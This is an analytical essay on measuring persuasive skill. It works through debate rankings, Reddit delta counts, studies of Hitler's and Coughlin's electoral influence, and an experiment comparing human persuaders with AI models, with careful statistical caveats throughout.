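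Winning a debate depends on how persuasive a speaker is relative to the opponent, so a win doesn't measure how far the speaker can move an audience. Suppose an audience's average support for a proposal starts at 50 on a 100-point scale. In one debate, the supporter can raise it by 12 points and the opponent can lower it by 10, so it ends at 52. In another, the supporter can raise it by 2 points and the opponent can't move it at all, so it also ends at 52. Both supporters win by the same margin, but the first can move the audience six times as far.

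Ratings based on wins have the same limitation. Luu, Tan and Smith (2019), in *Measuring Online Debaters' Persuasive Skill from Text over Time*, rated users of the website Debate.org with the Elo system from chess, which estimates A's chance of beating B as

1 / (1 + 10^(0.0025 × (B's rating − A's rating))).

Under the Elo system, a debater rated 2000 should beat one rated 1900 about 64% of the time. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so no Elo rating corresponds to a persuasive effect of zero. From these ratings alone, we can't conclude that a debater rated 2000 is twice as persuasive as one rated 1000, or that either debater changes anyone's mind.

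### How a small edge becomes a winning record

Suppose one debater's speeches average 78 points and another's average 75. Each score varies by chance, depending on the topic, the judges and how well the speaker slept. If the chance variation in a single speech has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.1, or about 3 points. The 3-point gap in skill is then about one standard deviation, so if the chance variation follows a bell curve, the better debater wins 84% of the time.

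| Lead in average score | Chance of winning one debate | Chance of winning five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% |
| 1.5 points | 69% | 16% |
| 3 points | 84% | 42% |
| 6 points | 98% | 89% |

The winner of a knockout tournament with 32 entrants has to win five debates in a row. A debater whose speeches score 3 points (4%) higher than everyone else's would win 42% of the titles, more than twenty times the average for the other 31 entrants, who would win less than 2% each.

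The win rate also depends on how noisy the judging is. If the organisers added enough judges to halve the chance variation, a debater with the same 3-point lead would win 98% of debates without having improved. A long winning streak is good evidence that someone is better than their opponents, but it could come from a large lead in skill or from a small lead with consistent judges.

### An AI against 20 experienced debaters

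In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each between 20 experienced human debaters and Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024. Five raters read each anonymised debate, chose a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked 6th of the 21 debaters by mean score.

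With five raters per debate, 51.2% would be 256 votes out of 500. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 56% if the votes were independent, and from about 41% to 61% if the five raters of a debate always agreed. Either way, the votes don't show that the model was better or worse than the average human it faced.

The model did better on scores than on votes. Only five of the 20 humans ranked above it by score, whereas about half should have by luck if all of them had been exactly as good as the model. Raters generally scored the model higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most matters of substance, including how convincing it was. Its style may therefore have raised its average score without winning it many more debates.

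The five humans above the model were not necessarily much better than the rest. Each human took part in five debates on average, which gives about 25 ratings per person. If chance alone gave single ratings a standard deviation of 20 points, each person's average would have a standard error of 4 points, and the best of 20 equally skilled debaters would appear to be about 7 points above the mean. The averages were probably noisier than this, because raters of the same debate react to the same speeches. A ranking based on so few debates is a poor guide to how far the best human debater exceeds the median one.

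Belluzzo and colleagues also asked raters for their own position before and after each debate. Raters tended to move towards the side they chose as the winner, whether it was the model or a human, but the direction of causation is unclear. Raters may have chosen a winner because that side changed their minds, or they may have decided who won first and then adjusted their stated opinions to match. The experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested persuasion more directly, because world-championship debaters tried to change the minds of members of the public.

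### Voters who already agree

On Debate.org, two users argued in writing over several rounds, and other users then voted. Luu and colleagues found that most voters didn't change their position after the debate, and that most tended to vote for the side they already agreed with. A debater could therefore win by defending a popular opinion.

To reduce this problem, they counted only the votes of people who disagreed with a debater beforehand but still found that debater's arguments more convincing, and treated the debater with more of these votes as the winner. This measures skill better but still doesn't count changed minds, since a voter can admire an argument and reject its conclusion.

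Even with this measure, the user who accepted a challenge won nearly 59% of the time. Users of the site attributed this to having the last word, or to being able to choose whom to debate. Someone who accepts only challenges from weak opponents can build an impressive record. Elo ratings should correct for the choice of opponent, but not for the advantage of speaking last.

The audience seems to matter at least as much as past success. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Modeling the Factors of User Success in Online Debate*, paired users who had taken part in the same number of debates. In each pair, one user won at least 70% of their later debates and the other won at most 30%. The researchers then tried to predict which was which:

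| Information used | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 51% |
| Success in the user's early debates | 64% |
| Number of words written | 70% |
| Who voted in whose debates | 71% |
| Social and language measures combined | 82% |

Early success predicts later success, so some of the difference between debaters lasts. But a user's position in the network of voters was a better predictor of success than their early record. Well-connected users may get friendlier audiences, or people who argue well may attract more voters. We can't tell which from the correlation, so this is another reason not to treat a win rate as a pure measure of skill.

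### Changed views on Reddit

The Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView comes closer to measuring persuasion. A user posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta" (Δ) and explains what changed. A reply doesn't have to beat an opponent's argument to earn a delta.

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) collected about 20,600 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. Nobody changed the poster's view in about 70% of the discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster. *ARGUS* (2026), which uses the same collection, counts 11,643 deltas, or 0.57 per post and roughly one per hundred comments.

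A delta is still a crude measure, because a minor concession counts as much as a complete reversal and there is no control group of posters who received no replies. The audience is also unusually receptive. *Change My View?* (2026) notes that the forum's users choose to take part in good-faith debate and that polarising political topics are under-represented. A debater who does well there may do much worse with the voters a canvasser meets.

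### How deltas are distributed

About 80% of the 13,254 users who had made at least ten top-level comments (direct replies to a post) by September 2017 had earned no deltas, according to *Analyzing Persuasion Strategies of Debaters on Social Media* (Wiegmann, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2022). The other 20% were split about equally between "good" debaters, who earned deltas for at least 5% of their comments, and "average" debaters, who earned them for less than 5%.

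Luck could produce much of this pattern even if the forum isn't made up of a few stars and a large majority who can't persuade anyone. If every user had a 2% chance of earning a delta with each comment, 82% of those who made ten comments would have none, but only 36% of those who made 50 would have none. We can't tell from the 80% figure whether persuasive skill has a heavy tail without knowing how many comments each user made.

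The group of good debaters also includes people who were just lucky. Anyone with one delta in 10 to 20 comments counts as good, because their success rate is at least 5%. A user with a true rate of 3% who makes ten comments has a 26% chance of earning at least one delta. Even with 200 comments, the same user would have about an 8% chance of reaching the 5% threshold.

Total deltas mostly reflect how much people post. Wiegmann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72 between a user's number of comments and number of deltas, so volume accounts for about half the variance in delta counts. The correlation between number of comments and success rate is only 0.02. Like a ranking of sellers by total sales, the forum's public leaderboard of deltas does not separate skill from volume.

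Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that users who had tried to change more views had higher success rates. The two studies define an attempt differently. Wiegmann and colleagues also matched good, average and poor debaters on their number of comments, which may have hidden a relationship between attempts and success. Either way, posting a lot doesn't by itself show that someone is unusually persuasive.

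Success also depends on when a challenger replies. In discussions that attracted at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Tan and colleagues found that early entry also helped people posting on the forum for the first time, so the advantage isn't only due to experts arriving early. A user who checks the forum constantly could have a much higher success rate than an equally skilled user who visits in the evening.

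Differences in the text itself are harder to identify. Tan and colleagues compared pairs of similarly worded replies to the same post, only one of which had earned a delta. Choosing the longer opening reply identified the successful one about 60% of the time, though length could reflect either skill or effort. Measures of how the reply's wording related to the original post raised the accuracy to about 65%. Successful replies used more new content words, which may mean they brought in points the poster hadn't considered.

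### Whether debaters get better

Tan and colleagues looked at users who had tried to change at least 16 views, divided each user's attempts into four equal periods, and found that their success rate didn't increase from one period to the next. Practice therefore may not explain the gap between ordinary and exceptional debaters. Frequent challengers may have been better from the start, perhaps because people who fail early give up. However, Tan and colleagues suggest that experienced users may develop a taste for harder posts, which would hide any improvement.

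Wiegmann and colleagues also found that good debaters did not improve, but that average debaters almost doubled their success rate over their time on the forum. Since an average debater's overall rate is below 5%, the gain is about 3 percentage points at most.

They also report that the gap between consecutive deltas shrinks sharply up to a user's fifth delta, which they take as a sign of learning. But they measure each gap as a fraction of all the user's comments, so a user with 20 deltas must have short gaps. Only users with many deltas contribute to the later part of the curve, so the gaps would shrink even if nobody learned anything.

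Luu and colleagues conclude that debaters on Debate.org do improve. They used each user's final Elo rating to predict the results of all their debates, and found more upsets in the early debates than in the late ones. If skill never changed, they argue, upsets should be equally common throughout. However, an Elo rating gives more weight to recent results, so a final rating should fit the late debates somewhat better even if skill is constant. Their more convincing evidence is that the 100 users whom their model rated highest wrote longer arguments and included more links over time, while the 100 lowest-rated users mostly didn't improve their style.

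Taken together, these studies suggest that practice helps some debaters a little. None of them shows ordinary debaters turning into exceptional ones.

### The advantage of a known name

Reddit users can see how many deltas a challenger has already earned, so past success may make the next argument more persuasive. Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022) tested this in a randomised experiment on r/ChangeMyView. Hiding users' status raised the persuasion rate for moderate-status users by 84% and lowered the rate for high-status users by 41%, relative to a control group.

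These effects are large enough to erase a threefold lead. Suppose high-status users persuade 9% of posters when status is visible, and moderate-status users persuade 3%. With status hidden, the rates would be about 5.3% and 5.5%. A sixfold lead would shrink to slightly less than twofold. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the top users lack skill, but it does suggest that their records overstate it by a factor of about three.

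The effect of status varied with how wordy the arguments were. Manzoor and colleagues interpret this as a sign that readers use status as a shortcut when they have a lot to take in. This is another case of cumulative advantage, because a few early deltas, earned by skill or luck, make later ones easier to get.

### From rankings to a human ceiling

Debate records can help identify people who might be near the human ceiling, because someone who keeps winning against strong opponents is very likely to be good at arguing. But we can't tell from their records how large their persuasive effect is. Likewise, an AI that outranks 99% of debaters could be far more persuasive than they are or only slightly more consistent.

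The forum could provide a better estimate. If a debater had a true success rate of 5% and made 200 comments, the standard error of their measured rate would be about 1.5 percentage points, so someone with a true rate of 15% would stand out. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to assign posts to debaters at random, hide the debaters' names and have them all reply equally early.

The combined success rate of everyone who replies is a rough upper limit on how well such a debater could do. In the busier discussions that Tan and colleagues studied, all the challengers together changed the poster's view about 30% of the time. Ten replies, each with an independent 3.5% chance of success, would produce the same rate. An exceptional debater might exceed it by thinking of an argument that none of the challengers did.

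## Famous orators: Hitler and Father Coughlin

The largest studies of persuaders cover only a few hundred professionals. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 0.1% chance of including someone whose talent occurs once in a million. This hardly matters if persuasive talent follows a bell curve, but if the distribution has a heavy tail, the studies could miss someone far better than anyone they sampled.

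Adolf Hitler and Charles Coughlin seem to be examples of exceptional persuaders. Hitler's party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and more than 37% in July 1932, while he toured Germany giving speeches. Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, drew about 30 million Americans a week to his radio talks in the 1930s. Researchers have estimated how many votes each man changed.

### Visited and unvisited counties in Germany

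Many German states banned Hitler from speaking in public in 1925. His party stagnated under the bans and later grew enormously, so his speeches looked decisive. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) tested whether they were, using records of 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban, and March 1933. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million.

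Hitler tended to visit populous places near airfields, so a simple comparison of visited and unvisited counties would mislead. Selb and Munzert worked in three steps:

1. They estimated each county's chance of a visit from its number of voters, its previous Nazi vote, how close the party was to gaining or losing a seat, local party membership, distance to an airfield, earlier visits, and speeches there by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker.
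2. They paired visited counties with unvisited ones that had nearly the same chance. A county counted as visited if its main town lay within 10 km of the venue. They left out places just beyond that, whose residents might have attended.
3. They compared how much the Nazi vote changed between elections in the two groups. If it rose by 14 points in a visited county and 13 in its match, the estimated effect would be 1 point.

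In their appendix, Selb and Munzert give estimates for four parliamentary elections and the 1932 presidential runoff, as shares of all eligible voters:

| Election | Change in matched unvisited counties | Estimated effect of visits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | +12.7 points | +0.4 | −2.0 to 2.8 |
| April 1932, presidential runoff | +4.0 | +1.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| July 1932 | +19.3 | −2.3 | −4.1 to −0.5 |
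| November 1932 | −4.9 | +0.2 | −0.6 to 1.0 |
| March 1933 | +11.1 | +0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 |

(The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.)

The Nazi vote rose by 13 and then 19 points in places where Hitler hadn't recently spoken. His visits therefore can't explain much of the rise, unless each speech won about as many votes elsewhere as it did nearby.

The only clearly positive result comes from the presidential runoff. President Hindenburg limited the campaign to six days and didn't campaign himself, while Hitler used a plane for the first time and made 21 appearances. The estimated effect of 1.2 points was far too small to win Hitler the election. The estimate is also based on only 26 pairs of counties, and with five elections tested, there is about a 23% chance of at least one significant result even if the speeches had no effect.

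The speeches probably didn't reduce the party's vote by 2.3 points in July 1932. Hitler spoke mostly in towns and cities, where his party was gaining less, and the estimate before matching was even lower, at −3.8. Matching may have removed only part of this bias, in which case the other estimates may also be slightly too low. When Selb and Munzert counted only visits in the last 12 weeks before the election, the estimate shrank to −0.8, which is indistinguishable from zero.

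Hitler's visits may also have had a very local effect. In finer data for 1930, the estimated effect is 2.4 points within 5 km of the venue and 1.0 within 10 km, though neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The effects may also have faded quickly, but Selb and Munzert got inconclusive results when they looked only at visits shortly before each election.

### What the county results leave out

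A speech could have a small effect on a county's vote but a large effect on the people in the hall. Suppose 10% of a county's voters attend a speech and it wins over a tenth of them. The county's Nazi vote would rise by only 1 percentage point, and an effect of that size is hard to rule out for most of these elections. Selb and Munzert had no records of how individual attendees voted, and many attendees may already have been supporters.

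Even a positive effect might not come from oratory. In 1930, turnout rose 2.4 percentage points less in counties Hitler visited than in matched counties. Selb and Munzert suggest that violence around Nazi events may have kept opponents at home.

The comparison would also miss any effect that newspapers spread evenly across the country. Selb and Munzert think this effect was limited, because most of the press was regional, public media were mostly hostile to Hitler, and the party's own national paper had a low circulation. They cite a 2015 study by Adena and colleagues, who found that areas with more exposure to radio gave the Nazis less support before they took power, but more support soon afterwards, once the party controlled broadcasting. The county estimates don't measure Hitler's influence as a dictator whose opponents had no airtime.

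### Coughlin and the hills between stations and listeners

Radio allows a better test because hills and mountains weaken a signal. Suppose two counties are 80 miles from the same transmitter, but a ridge weakens the signal to one of them. Without the ridge, both would receive the programme equally well, so if they are otherwise similar but vote differently, the programme is a likely cause.

Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, applied this idea to the 1936 presidential election. Coughlin had supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1933, but by 1936 was calling him a liar and a tool of bankers and communists. Wang calculated how strong the signal from Coughlin's 33 stations was in each county, and how strong it would have been over flat ground. He then compared counties in the same state that would have had the same flat-ground signal, adjusting for their own terrain, population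 and past votes. His main analysis leaves out most of the South, where Coughlin had no stations.

A signal one standard deviation stronger cut Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 points, or about 4% of his average share. Nearly all of that went to the Republicans. Coughlin had co-founded a new party to run against Roosevelt, but the estimated gain for all the smaller parties was only 0.4 points and not clearly different from zero. Despite his popularity, Coughlin seems to have found it easier to turn people against Roosevelt than to win votes for his own candidate. Both effects were larger in the most Catholic quarter of counties, where Roosevelt lost 3.4 points and the smaller parties gained 1.4.

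Wang's checks make the result fairly convincing. The strength of Coughlin's signal in 1936 didn't predict how counties had voted from 1920 to 1932, and signals from network stations that didn't carry him had no clear effect. Wang also compared how each county's vote changed between 1932 and 1936, and estimated Roosevelt's loss at about 1.5 points or slightly more.

### From counties to listeners

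Wang also estimated the effect per listener. In a 1938 poll, people recalled whether they had listened to Coughlin regularly before the election. The stronger signal raised the share who said yes by 12.1 points. If the 2.4-point drop in Roosevelt's vote share came entirely from these extra listeners, he lost about 20 votes for every 100 of them.

Wang emphasises a higher figure, 28%, which he gets by dividing those 20 points by the 71% of people who he predicts would have voted for Roosevelt without Coughlin. This is a persuasion rate, here meaning the share of listeners who abandoned Roosevelt, out of those who would otherwise have voted for him. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) points out in a study of television debates that such rates can never be smaller than the average effect, because they divide it by a number below one.

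In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang compared Coughlin's persuasion rate of 28% with about 11% for Fox News and a typical range of 6% to 20% for news media. The 28% estimate has a standard error of 8.9 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 46%. Coughlin was probably more persuasive than most media outlets, but it's unclear by how much.

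The calculation also assumes that the signal changed votes only through regular listeners. If it added as many occasional listeners as regular ones, and both groups responded equally, the loss would be about 10 votes per 100 listeners instead of 20.

Roosevelt's total loss is even less certain. About 27.5% of Americans said they listened to Coughlin regularly. If Roosevelt lost 20 votes per 100 listeners, he would have lost about 5.5 points nationwide. But in Wang's model, Roosevelt would have won 71% of the vote outside the South instead of 58% if every county had received only the weakest signal, a gap of 12 points. Roosevelt still carried 46 of the 48 states.

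### Reach and effect per listener

Coughlin's regular listeners heard him many times. If a typical listener heard 40 Sunday talks and the effects simply added up, a loss of 20 points would be half a point per talk. That is close to Kalla and Broockman's estimate of 0.58 points for one personal contact before an American general election. So Coughlin may not have been much more persuasive per encounter than an ordinary canvasser, but he held people's attention for months, which few canvassers could do.

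Reach alone can produce enormous differences in output. Suppose a canvasser, Hitler and Coughlin each shifted the vote by half a point among the people who heard them:

| Persuader | People reached | Votes moved |
|---|---|---|
| Canvasser, one day of 12 conversations | 12 | 0.06 |
| Hitler, one speech to an average crowd | 12,500 | 62 |
| Coughlin, one broadcast | 30 million | 150,000 |

Even if Coughlin were no more persuasive than the canvasser, he would move 2.5 million times as many votes in an afternoon as the canvasser does in a day. He reached more than six times as many people in one week as attended all of Hitler's public appearances over six years.

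Wang's method measures the effect of the programme, so it can't separate Coughlin's talent from his circumstances. In the interview, Wang mentions a remarkable voice, but also the Depression, people's trust in a priest, and the small number of rival speakers on early radio. A fair test of talent would compare Coughlin with an ordinary speaker who had the same stations, audience and message. Rush Limbaugh also seems to have moved votes. *Competing for Attention* (2022) links exposure to his talk show with a higher Republican vote in 2016 and 2020.

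### Why fame is poor evidence of skill

We remember Hitler as a great orator partly because he came to power. An equally gifted speaker whose party stayed at 3% of the vote would be mostly forgotten, so a list of famous orators leaves out most of the people we'd need for a fair comparison.

Suppose that 10 of a country's 10,000 politicians are brilliant speakers, and that brilliance raises a politician's chance of becoming famous from 1% to 3%. On average, about 100 ordinary speakers and 0.3 brilliant ones would become famous. Even if every brilliant speaker became famous, they would make up only 10 of the 110 or so famous politicians. People who are famous specifically for their speeches are more likely to be brilliant speakers, but their reputations also depend on what happened afterwards.

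Hitler's record shows how much circumstances mattered. He made 84 public appearances in the 14 months before the May 1928 election, to crowds that averaged about 1,900 where estimates exist, and his party won less than 3% of the vote. Before the July 1932 election, his crowds averaged about 18,500. He may have improved with practice, and Prussia still banned him from speaking in 1928, but between the two elections Germany also fell into mass unemployment and his party's organisation grew much larger. Skill and circumstances probably multiplied each other, as a seller's closing rate and territory do. By March 1933 he was head of the government, and his party was relying more on repression than on winning votes.

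According to a Hertie School press release, Selb and Munzert consider Hitler's charisma as a speaker less important than political and economic conditions. That is plausible, but they measured only the effect of his visits and didn't compare it with the effect of unemployment.

Coughlin's career depended just as heavily on access to an audience. In late 1939, the National Association of Broadcasters introduced a rule against discussing controversial issues in sponsored programmes. Almost no station would sell him airtime after that, and he went off the air in 1940, although he was presumably as persuasive as before.

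### Small followings and pivotal people

These estimates don't rule out extraordinary persuaders, because vote shares are a poor measure of some kinds of influence. The average German county in Selb and Munzert's data had about 41,000 eligible voters. If a speech turned 100 of them into devoted activists, the Nazi vote would rise by at most a quarter of a percentage point, too little for the study to detect. Those activists could still raise money, recruit their neighbours or attack opponents for years.

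Selb and Munzert estimate that the Nazi Party grew from about 30,000 members in May 1928 to 556,000 in July 1932. They found no systematic difference in later local party growth between places Hitler visited and places he didn't, but their membership samples were too small to detect a jump immediately after a speech.

Coughlin does seem to have encouraged a small and extreme following. Wang found that a radio signal one standard deviation stronger in the late 1930s made a city about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. Only 54 cities had a branch in 1940, so this influence would barely have shown up in a national election.

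A persuader might also matter by convincing a single powerful listener. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler head of the government in January 1933, less than three months after the Nazi vote had fallen. Whoever changed Hindenburg's mind may have affected history more than any speech to a crowd, and no comparison of counties could detect that effect. Selb and Munzert also left out 111 of Hitler's non-public appearances, most of them speeches to party officials, who could pass his message on or act on it.

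But stories about pivotal conversations have the same selection bias as stories about great speeches. Historians record the adviser who won over a president, but rarely the dozens who tried and failed. To find out whether some people are exceptionally good at persuading others in conversation, researchers would need records of the failed attempts too.

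## The 2025–26 experiment that gave experts and AI the same task

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues gave ordinary people, tournament winners, professional canvassers and champion debaters much the same persuasion task and compared them all with AI. Their four studies cover 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Experiments can record every conversation, including failed attempts, which historians know little about for famous persuaders.

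### The task

Three of the studies measured attitudes by having participants rate a policy before and after a text conversation. A control group had a neutral chat instead. Each rating was the average of three 0–100 scales. The ten British policies included keeping the monarchy, banning social media for under-16s, raising the state pension age, and returning historic objects such as the Parthenon Marbles.

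The two sides alternated messages for up to ten turns, and participants could leave after the second. The median conversation lasted 6 turns and 14 minutes. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

The human persuaders had to write each message during the conversation. The software stopped everyone from pasting text, so that nobody could copy an AI's arguments, and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply.

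### What each group was paid and how it prepared

The random laypeople came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. They did not know the policies in advance and had no practice. The tournament winners also came from Prolific, but had first beaten most of the other entrants at the same task.

The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies they could argue most persuasively, and every other group had to use those policies. Later, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching and a second attempt.

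Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI would earn an extra £7.50 per conversation.

| Group | People | Conversations | Hourly pay | Preparation | Gain over control (95% interval) |
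|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 1,108 | £12 | None | 4.7 points (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 993 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
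| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 1,081 | £30 | The above, their first attempt and 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |

The elite debaters were about 1.8 times as persuasive as random laypeople before coaching and about twice as persuasive after it. The groups differed in pay and preparation as well as talent, and these ratios probably overstate the effect of talent because the debaters had the most preparation and chose the policies.

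The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, despite their thousands of conversations. They may have been less used to arguing about policy, and they had no paid time for research. Much of what they had learned on doorsteps may also be useless in a text chat, where nobody can see a friendly face or hear a confident voice.

### How much individuals differed

The differences between people in the same group look small. Hackenburg and colleagues initially estimated the spread between the elite debaters at zero, meaning that the debaters' results varied no more than luck alone would produce. They replaced that estimate with 0.7 points, which came from pooling the groups in the first two studies. If the debaters' skill follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best of the 56 would be only about 1.6 points above their average of 8.3.

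The highest of the 318 individual estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. The AI's gain in the same analysis was 13.9. (The 318 estimates cover 275 people, because the returning debaters have two each, and they don't include the canvassers.)

We can learn little from the figure of 9.9 about how good the best debater was. Shrinkage pulled the individual estimates almost all the way to each group's average, so the highest estimate is only 0.2 points above the average for coached debaters.

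The debaters had about 18 conversations each on their first attempt. Some people barely move whoever talks to them and others change their minds a lot, and the published margins of error imply that the outcome of a single conversation has a standard deviation of roughly 17 or 18 points. An average over 18 conversations then has a standard error of about 4 points, nearly six times the estimated spread in skill. With these figures, a debater whose raw average was 10 points above the group's would have a shrunk estimate only 0.3 points above it.

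Measuring one debater's effect with a standard error of 1 point would take about 300 conversations, or 70 hours of chatting, even if the researchers knew the control group's average exactly.

The estimate of 0.7 is quite uncertain. The main paper doesn't give an interval for it, but the sample sizes allow a rough calculation. A study of this size would produce an estimate of zero about 15% of the time if the debaters' true spread were 2 points, and about 2% of the time if it were 3 points. Combining all four groups narrows the range somewhat, and the pooled spread could plausibly be between zero and about 2 points.

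This range matters a lot for the best human persuaders:

| True spread between coached debaters | Expected effect of the best of 43 | Chance that a new coached debater would beat the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 11.2 points | Almost zero |
| 1.3 points | 12.5 points | 0.06% |
| 2 points | 14.1 points | 2% |

(These figures assume a bell curve around 9.7 points and an AI effect of 13.9.)

Hackenburg and colleagues calculate, from their best estimate of the spread in persuasiveness within each group, that a new persuader from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. If the spread were at the upper end of the plausible range, the best coached debater would be about as persuasive as the AI.

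Their test without shrinkage doesn't rule this out either. It found fewer people who beat the AI than chance would produce if everyone were as good as the AI, so most of the persuaders were clearly less persuasive. But the test would usually miss a rare exception. A debater with a true effect of 16 points, 2 more than the AI, would have only about a 13% chance of showing a significant lead after 18 conversations.

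### What the tournament implies about ordinary people

The tournament is another way to estimate how much people differ in persuasiveness. Over three weeks, 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations in four elimination rounds. Hackenburg and colleagues invited roughly the top 10% to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

If skill follows a bell curve and the tournament perfectly identified the 87 most persuasive entrants, the winners would be the top 7.5% and would average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points, they should beat random laypeople by about 1.3 points, but the actual winners led by 2.5 points.

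The mismatch is worse than it looks, because no tournament could pick the best people perfectly from so few conversations. The winners had about 13 each before the main experiment, which gives their averages a standard error of nearly 5 points. Many of the people who advanced must have been lucky. If we simplify the tournament to a single round with 13 conversations per person, the expected lead is much smaller:

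| True spread between laypeople | Winners' lead with perfect selection | Winners' lead with 13 conversations each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 1.3 points | 0.2 points |
| 1.3 points | 2.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 2.0 points | 3.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 2.5 points |

For talent alone to explain the whole lead, the standard deviation among laypeople would have to be about 2.7 points, nearly four times the pooled estimate. That is large relative to the average layperson's effect of 4.7 points. A layperson two standard deviations above the mean would then have an effect of about 10 points, similar to the average coached debater's.

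There is some evidence for a wider spread. The published chance that a new tournament winner would beat the AI is 0.09%, which implies an estimated spread of about 2.1 points among winners. This is close to the spread of about 2.4 points that would remain among winners if the spread among all entrants were 2.7. But the 2.1-point estimate is based on only about 11 conversations per winner in the main experiment, so it could easily be wrong by a couple of points.

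It also makes sense for laypeople to vary more than elite debaters, because years of competition remove most weak debaters and those who remain have learned similar techniques. A random sample of the public includes people who can't spell, who insult their partner or who have never argued about politics.

The other explanation is that the winners had better conditions. They earned twice the hourly rate of the random laypeople, plus bonuses that averaged about £8 per conversation. They knew the policies four days in advance and had already done the task about 13 times. Someone paid £12 an hour for an unfamiliar task might just send a few short replies.

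The evidence on practice is mixed. Coaching and a second attempt improved the debaters' results by only about 1 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5). But the debaters were already experienced, and laypeople may gain much more from their first few attempts than champions gain from later ones. On the other hand, the winners had little feedback to learn from during the tournament, because they found out only whether they had advanced, not which conversations had changed anyone's mind.

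The 2.5-point lead is also uncertain. Its rough interval is about 1 to 4 points, so the winners' true advantage may be considerably smaller. If talent explained half of a 2.5-point lead, the spread among laypeople would still need to be almost 2 points. A spread of 1 to 2 points seems more likely than 0.7, and pay, notice and practice probably explain much of the winners' lead.

An experiment could settle this quite easily. Researchers would give a random half of a new group of laypeople the same pay, advance notice and practice as the winners, and measure how much of the 2.5-point gap remained between that half and people chosen by tournament.

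### The AI's lead

The AI beat every group, leading random laypeople by 8.2 points, canvassers by 5.9, tournament winners by 5.6, elite debaters by 4.6 and coached debaters by 4.1. None of the intervals around these leads includes zero.

The AI's estimated effect is 13.9 points in the first two studies and about 12.9 with the third included. Its estimated lead over the uncoached debaters is 6.0 points when compared within the first two studies, instead of 4.6. With either estimate, the AI was roughly 1.4 times as persuasive as the coached debaters and almost three times as persuasive as random laypeople.

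The researchers used six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the attitude studies, they told all six models to persuade by providing information, which had worked best in earlier research. The humans could argue as they liked.

The AI's lead over humans was statistically significant on each of the ten policies, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was larger among people who initially disagreed. The lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale. It was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the policy (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0).

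The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions meant to close the gap. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but most of the AI's lead remained.

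### Message length and speed

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI started responding in less than a second and averaged 294 words per reply. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this difference in throughput (how much text a persuader can produce in a given time) explained the AI's lead.

The researchers delayed some of the AI's replies by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average length of 51 words. Models don't follow word limits very precisely, so the researchers adjusted the target each day. If a model had averaged 60 words per message so far, they asked it for shorter messages until its overall average approached the debaters'.

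With these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller than without the limits, a drop about the size of the unrestricted AI's lead over the debaters.

Coached debaters were about as persuasive as the AI when both wrote at the same pace, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of message length from that of speed. The AI's lead might have come mostly from writing longer messages rather than from sending them faster.

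Longer messages may help because they contain more facts. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Groups that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. On a logarithmic scale, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variance in average persuasive effect across the human and AI groups. That figure comes from a small number of group averages, and groups that made more claims also differed in other ways.

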